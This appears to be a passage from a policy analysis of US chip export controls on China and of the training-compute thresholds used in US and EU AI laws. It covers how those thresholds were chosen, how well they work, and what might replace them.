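The opposing argument is that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it lacked. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), published on a Chinese local government's website, says the controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency. This mechanism is clearest in software. Chinese chips have had buggy, poorly documented software, and Epoch AI expected developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them. Huawei needed a leading AI developer to make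 its chips useful, and DeepSeek needed chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Because DeepSeek publishes much of this software work, its improvements also make Huawei's chips more attractive to other developers.

China would have wanted its own chips even without the 2022 rule. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that domestic production was under way years before the AI boom. The Chinese news article *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (凤凰网, 2026) dates the industry's awakening to May 2019, when the US put Huawei on the Entity List. When the H20 became available again in 2025, officials in Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. The 2022 rule can therefore only have hastened a push for independence that was already strong.

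The shortage of Huawei chips suggests that the chip ban has not sped up Chinese chipmaking much so far. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra customers cannot raise its output until its suppliers get better machines and more memory, which the other half of the controls restricts. The ban probably did bring the software forward by some years. If Chinese factories catch up in the 2030s, that software will be ready for them, and the diversion could outlast the delay.

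### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The second policy uses computing power to decide which models deserve attention. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

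In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of the amount of training compute at which regulators might start to worry. The group came from AI companies, universities and AI governance institutes, and included several people concerned about catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the same number, requiring companies training larger models to report their plans and safety tests to the government. The threshold was about five times the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, the largest model known at the time.

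European negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. The European Commission said this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither government had evidence that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. The Europeans chose a number just below the best existing models, after the Americans had chosen one just above them.

| Text | Limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
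| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | The governor vetoed it |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26, for exports of model weights | Never enforced |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Signed into law |

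The executive order lasted less than fifteen months, but its compute threshold is now in the laws of two states. The order's requirement that companies report to the federal government is gone, and the states mostly require them to publish their safety plans instead.

Without a compute limit, lawmakers would have needed another way to single out the most important models. The EU's rules for online platforms, for example, apply extra duties to services with more than 45 million users. A similar test for AI would have covered popular chatbots but missed a powerful model that its developer used only internally, a case that greatly worries safety researchers. The choice of compute as the measure is therefore a plausible example of redirection. The exact threshold matters less, unless it changes which models the law covers or what companies do.

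### Did the number change anything?

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay on how to measure AI progress. It reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. This is awkward for the American laws, which use 10^26 operations as a threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the compute finding.

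California's law probably still applies to Anthropic. Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of its models, so the largest may be above the limit, and one such model is enough to make a company of Anthropic's size publish a safety framework. The law requires a separate report only for each new model above the limit. But Anthropic has published such reports for its smaller models too, as it did before the law existed, so for these models, at least, the limit has not determined what the public learns.

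There is also little sign that the law changed what Anthropic built. A company trying to avoid it would have reason to stop just below 10^26, but not to go much lower. Kaplan wrote that many of the models had used "considerably less", which looks more like ordinary cost-saving. A fuller test would compare training runs across companies and look for a cluster just under the limit.

The disclosure also matters for the chip controls. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. If all of Horinger's computing power, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, went into one training run, the site would reach 10^26 operations in about 36 days. So a data centre with 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity could supply as many operations as most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, provided its engineers could keep the chips working together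 and match Anthropic's methods. This helps explain how Chinese models can be months behind when Chinese chips are years behind. The shortage is a bigger problem when a company wants to run hundreds of experiments or serve millions of customers.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew a gloomier conclusion, that international agreements based on monitoring large computing sites might fail because smaller, unmonitored ones could already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models had needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then had cut this to about 10^26. On those guesses the danger still starts around the American limit, but the same model would have been three times over it before.

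### A first filter, and what might replace it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the limits as a first filter. Regulators can use them to find models that might be risky and require notification and closer testing. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on the test results. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and the limits exclude most small companies because large runs are expensive. The paper also recommends updating the limits and combining them with other measures. The EU's law allows for this, because the Commission can change the limit, add models below it, and exempt models above it if their developers show that they are not especially risky.

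A fixed compute threshold covers more models as spending on AI grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal bill drafted by Anthropic for this reason. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says the bill's threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers.

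At the same time, better methods let more capable models stay below the limit. The think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model with given abilities falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations. If better methods alone cut the operations needed threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below even the European limit. Raising the limit would meet Sacks's objection but make this problem worse.

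Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, which would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a regulator with a small staff, but it would eventually exempt a model as dangerous as the one that prompted the rule.

Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company set itself limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it should remain meaningful for longer than a count of operations. But it does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models now acquire many of their abilities.

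Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regulating how companies divide their computing rather than regulating single models. Companies would disclose the shares that go to customers, safety and research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. The policy would cover a company that trains many small models, but auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and much safety work also improves the product.

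### Date, form and persistence

Safety researchers probably brought the chip controls forward by between a few months and two years. The researchers had less influence on when lawmakers acted on AI models, because ChatGPT had already made the issue urgent.

Both policies would quite likely have taken another form without them. The alternative for chips was a longer list of banned companies, and for models it was a test based on users or revenue. The difference has mattered more for chips, because a rule for the whole country changed what every Chinese developer could buy, while companies like Anthropic already published most of what the state laws require.

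The chip rules have changed at least five times in four years, and two presidents have used them for different purposes. Their effects may still be hard to undo, because Chinese engineers will keep the software they wrote for Huawei's chips even if Nvidia returns. The 10^26 threshold has not changed in three years and has mostly been used to decide who has to file a report, but the models it was meant to single out increasingly fall below it. Starting in January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definition.
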